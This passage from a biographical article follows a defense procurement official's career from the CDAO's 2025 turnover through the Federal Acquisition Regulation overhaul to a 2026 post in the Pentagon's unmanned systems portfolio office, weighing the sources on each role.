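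Many others left around the same time. Plumb left in January 2025, as the administration changed. Berntsen, who had presented the Advana plan with Evangelista, had left by spring, as had the head of the Defense Digital Service and her team. The new administration was cutting the federal workforce and offering employees early exits, and officials were discussing whether to merge the CDAO with other organizations, including the Defense Innovation Unit. One official told DefenseScoop that the office was "clearly in crisis." Another defended the department's personnel changes as a way to match people to the organization's needs.

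DefenseScoop did not report why Evangelista left. Some of the people who left that spring took the government's offers and others simply chose to go, and she could have been in either group. She stayed in federal procurement.

### Rewriting the rulebook

On April 15, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that led to the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul, the name officials gave to a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. In May, the government's central purchasing agency, GSA (2025), announced that the White House's procurement policy office is leading the work in partnership with the Defense Department and other agencies.

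Evangelista had joined the effort by July 28, when she and Evans spoke on a podcast from the national security outlet War on the Rocks. *Solving the Pentagon's Acquisition Puzzle* (Evangelista and Evans, 2025) covers why the Pentagon's bureaucracy does not match the fast purchasing it says it wants, and its introduction calls her a strategic adviser supporting the team. A later speaker biography from AFCEA NOVA describes her as "one of the leaders" of the campaign. Both descriptions could be accurate if the campaign had many leaders, but the earlier, more modest one is safer. The podcast page also credits her with seven years of rapid purchasing at the Army's cyber program, the JAIC and the CDAO, which would put the start of her Army cyber work in about 2018, a year before she first appears there by name.

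Changing a federal regulation normally means publishing a proposal, taking comments and then issuing a final rule. The overhaul's leaders took a quicker route. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), agencies adopted the new text through class deviations, which are permissions to depart from the published FAR across a whole category of contracts. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, did not announce the first of three sets of proposed rules until June 2026, so contracting officers were working under the new text before the usual public comment process had taken place. It is not known which parts of the overhaul Evangelista worked on.

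By February 2026 she was a senior adviser on acquisition policy to the assistant secretary of war for industrial base policy, whose office works to maintain the supply of companies the military depends on. AFCEA NOVA describes her task as reducing regulatory friction and removing barriers for non-traditional vendors.

At the chapter's luncheon in Reston, Virginia, that month, Evangelista said of the FAR rewrite that behavior "will not change just because the words on the page changed," GovCIO Media reported. She said officials already had most of the authority they needed but did not use it, because a failed purchase could end a career. She blamed a "frozen middle" of managers between senior leaders and frontline staff, and asked leaders what they would do when someone failed. Rock Island's quick awards under the old FAR support her point about existing authority.

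Her advice to staff, that they not wait for a policy or a leader to save them, is harder to accept. If fear of punishment holds people back, a contracting officer who goes first takes the risk before anyone has promised protection, with their own name on the contract. Evangelista did ask leaders to provide that protection, but a cautious official could reasonably want to see it before taking the chance.

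### Unmanned systems

Evangelista's most recent known post is acquisition director for the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems, a title given in her undated biography in George Mason University's *Baroni Podcast Series*. The secretary of war created that office on June 29, 2026, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), so she almost certainly took the job after the advisory post. The biography's "15 years" of experience would point to 2024, but the same figure appears in her CDAO biography and was almost certainly copied from it.

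The new office handles unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, the software that lets them operate on their own, and defenses against them. It does not cover programs that already count as major defense acquisitions. Its manager reports to the deputy secretary of war and has unusually wide powers, including making milestone decisions for programs in the portfolio and telling the armed services' contracting offices to put unmanned systems first. The manager can also act as senior procurement executive when speed requires it. At the CDAO, Pikar held both the milestone decision and senior procurement executive roles for a much smaller set of programs. The memo gives these roles to the manager and does not mention an acquisition director.

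The manager had 30 days from appointment to begin hiring for functions that included contracting, so Evangelista probably arrived in the second half of 2026. One of the office's tasks is to merge the department's online marketplaces for unmanned systems into one, with common rules for who may submit products and who may see them. This is close to her earlier work, but whether she runs the project is not public. A single marketplace would spare buyers from searching several, but the memo also forbids anyone in the department to start a new one for unmanned systems without the manager's approval. Tradewinds began as a small team's experiment, and a similar team would now need that approval to start a drone marketplace.
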